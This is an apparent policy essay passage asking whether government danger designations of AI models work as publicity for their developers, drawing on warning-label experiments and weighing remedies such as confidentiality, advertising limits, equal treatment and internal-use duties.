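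In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found evidence for the forbidden fruit effect in three experiments on violent television programmes, summarised in Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Warning labels increased people's interest, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was particularly strong among people who tend to resist instructions. Warnings also attracted more interest than labels that only described the violence. In a 1992 experiment by Simmons, students ranked a rock album higher if they had heard that it was the only one of nine declared legally obscene in Great Britain. Both results seem to favour Delangue, because an official body had disapproved in each case.

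But these experiments gave people very little information besides the warning. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, note that most earlier researchers had used short descriptions of films and games, with the warning in bold capitals or otherwise made prominent. They showed 657 Dutch pupils real DVD and game covers with ordinary rating symbols, and the symbols added no appeal. Results conflict even with realistic materials, though. De Cock and Van Looy found that both teenagers and adults wanted games more when the covers carried a warning.

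Gosselt and colleagues describe a review of earlier studies in which the average effect of restrictions on the attraction of media was modest for males and close to zero for females. The attraction grew from the age of eight to about 22 and then declined, and most people who choose software for a hospital or a bank are well over 22. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, a later review by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, found that content warnings either made no difference to whether people engaged with the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to.

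Wanting a product is also different from choosing it. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) offered 360 students a choice of three cream cheeses. One group saw the fat content, another saw the fat content and a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no label. Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese about as much as those who saw no label, and somewhat more than those who saw only the fat content, though the latter difference was not quite significant. But both labels made students choose lower-fat cheese. These results don't fully support Bushman's conclusion that the warning had only made people want the fatty product more.

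In a cafeteria field test reported in *The Effect of Graphic Warnings on Sugary-Drink Purchasing*, graphic warnings had the more usual effect of deterring buyers. They reduced sugary drinks' share of purchases from 21.4% to 18.2%, mostly because customers bought water instead.

The effect of a danger label on AI customers probably depends a great deal on who the model harms. Fat harms the person who eats it, so a warning gives that person a reason to stop. Bushman notes that people find it easier to dismiss warnings about television violence, because they think the violence affects others. A model that is good at hacking mainly endangers people other than its customer, whose own risk is that the government might take the model away. Security companies also want to buy the same ability that makes the model dangerous. A danger label may therefore deter AI customers less than a health warning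 deters shoppers.

Experiments on delay may be the most relevant, since a restricted model often goes on sale later. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed 71 smokers an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and let them order packs for delivery within a day or after three months. They then ran a similar test with 74 women and an artificial sweetener, asking some to buy at once and others two weeks later.

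| Average number of packs or packages ordered | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, delivery after three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, bought at once | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, bought two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |

In both cases the warning reduced immediate purchases and increased delayed ones. Steinhart and colleagues think people forget the details of the risk but remember that the advertiser seemed honest. If AI customers behave similarly, a company that says "we held this model back because it was dangerous" might lose a few customers that week and gain more when the model goes on sale.

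These studies were small, with about 18 people in each group, and a few participants who ordered many packs could have produced much of the difference. Participants also saw the warning in the company's own advertisement. The researchers tried to test whether people react differently to voluntary and compulsory warnings, but most participants didn't believe the warning was voluntary. So the experiments can't show whether a government designation would work better or worse than a developer's own announcement.

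### What is known about AI customers

No published study appears to have measured how a danger label affects an AI company's sales. Sales figures alone wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because Anthropic announced a danger and a much better model at the same time. New customers may have wanted the model's abilities and cared little about the warning. A fair comparison would need two models of similar ability with only one labelled, or an experiment in which corporate buyers saw the same test results with and without a government finding.

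Share prices have the same problem. Investors in Anthropic's November share offering knew that the company had withheld Mythos Preview and that the government had switched off its successors. The price reflects both admiration for a powerful product and fear of another shutdown, and their effects can't be separated.

The available evidence from June suggests that customers worried about losing access. Legion LegalTech called the harm to its business existential. Sakana used the order to advertise a model without the risk of export controls, the opposite of Apple's approach. Both examples are anecdotes, and Legion had a legal reason to stress the harm, but they are at least as good as the evidence on the other side.

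The cost of a restriction is easier to see. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, pointed out that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. If a model would sell evenly for 120 days, an 18-day shutdown would leave 102, and the label would have to raise daily sales by about 18% to make up the loss. A 13-day delay would require an increase of about 12%. The true figures would be lower if customers switched to the same company's older models in the meantime, as many of Anthropic's probably did.

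Ball also thought that a long restriction would undermine the industry's investment plans, because nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Sacks, who accuses Amodei of overstating the dangers, warned that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Both describe a restriction too expensive to be worth having for publicity. The marketing theory is much more plausible for short restrictions and for models with many paying partners.

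The danger also seems to have been real. Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing on 11 June that, according to Rudd of the National Security Agency (NSA), Mythos had got into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This account is second-hand, and Warner was arguing for compulsory testing, but it agrees with the public evidence that the model was very good at breaking into computers. People on social media then cited his remark to claim falsely that the NSA had confirmed a breach, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains. This gave Anthropic publicity that it could hardly have bought, though nothing suggests that the company sought it.

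A company can believe its own warning and also profit from it, so evidence that the danger is real doesn't rule out marketing, or vice versa. Governments need to know whether the warning is accurate and whether the prospect of publicity gives developers a reason to exaggerate.

### Keeping designations out of advertisements

Governments have several ways to reduce the publicity value of a designation, though each one costs something in openness or safety.

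Officials could keep their findings confidential by telling only the developer. The covered frontier model designation already allows this, because the order doesn't require officials to publish their findings. But customers may notice a restriction even if the finding behind it is secret, and a publicly traded company may have to tell its shareholders if officials halt an important product. A developer could also leak a flattering version of a secret finding, and outsiders would have no way to check it. Secrecy would also reduce safety, because other developers and the organisations that attackers might target wouldn't learn about the danger.

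A rule could stop a developer from using a danger finding to sell its model while leaving it free to publish test results. Similarly, US drug rules bar a company from promoting a drug that is still under investigation, or claiming in promotion that it is safe or effective for the use under study, but let it share scientific findings. The Investment Advisers Act is perhaps a closer match, because it lets an adviser say that it has registered with the government but not suggest that the government has approved its abilities.

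Either rule would have applied to Apple's advertisement. A misleading claim such as "classified as a weapon" has little constitutional protection in commercial advertising, but courts do protect truthful claims, so a complete ban on mentioning a designation might not survive a legal challenge. It also wouldn't stop journalists, senators or admirers from giving the designation free publicity. The main danger is that cautious lawyers would cut warnings from system cards in case a regulator treated them as promotion. An explicit exemption for safety reports would help, although some developers would then put promotional claims in those reports.

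If officials published exactly what a model had done to earn the label, customers could see how little it meant for other uses. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what a test measured and whether that matches the claim someone draws from it. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies use to support much broader claims about reasoning. Similarly, a model that can take over a practice network isn't necessarily better at reviewing contracts.

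This remedy follows from Lambert's complaint about vague rules, but it has limits. The restriction on Apple's G4 was based on a published number, and the company still made a misleading advertisement out of it. Because the number was public, other people could check the claim and explain what was wrong with it. However, published criteria are easier to game, and attackers can learn from them which abilities officials fear most.

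**Equal treatment.** A label loses much of its advertising value when every comparable model carries it. If officials had restricted three companies in June, none could have claimed that its product was uniquely dangerous. Anthropic has also asked for equal treatment, but because it doesn't want to be the only company restricted. An equal-treatment rule would require officials to test rival models at about the same time and by the same methods, which takes staff and could delay an urgent order. It might also make officials reluctant to act, since restricting three popular services is harder than restricting one. A sensible exception would let them restrict the first model at once and take a few weeks to examine the others.

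**Duties on internal use.** A developer that gets publicity from a restriction on public use of its model may still use that model to build the next one. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) also quoted, objected to this in June. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but argued that any company that wants one and has the best model should make sure its own staff can't use that model. Under such a rule, a developer would have much more to lose by requesting a label insincerely, because it would give up its own use of the model.

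A ban on internal use could deter strong developers more than weak ones. A strong model is more useful for research, so the ban would cost its developer more, whereas Spence's theory requires a signal to cost the strong developer less. In the earlier example, a ban that added 50 to the strong developer's cost and 10 to the weak one's would leave only the weak developer willing to apply. A total ban would also stop the company from using the model to study its own safeguards. Requiring the company to monitor internal use, limit internet access and report accidents would protect the public while allowing research to continue, though it would do less to discourage publicity-seekers.

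A designation could expire after a fixed time or when comparable models became widely available. This would stop a company from advertising a restriction that no longer meant much, such as the G4's outdated limit. But a dangerous model might go on general release because an agency was too busy to renew the order. Customers might also take the end of a restriction as government approval, so officials would need to state whether they had retested the model or just let the time run out.

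A company can keep using the label in its marketing after the restriction expires, and Steinhart and colleagues' results suggest that the label may help sales more once the danger seems distant. In 2014, fourteen years after the export limit rose, Apple's tribute to 30 years of the Mac still described the G4 as so powerful that the government had classified it as a weapon.
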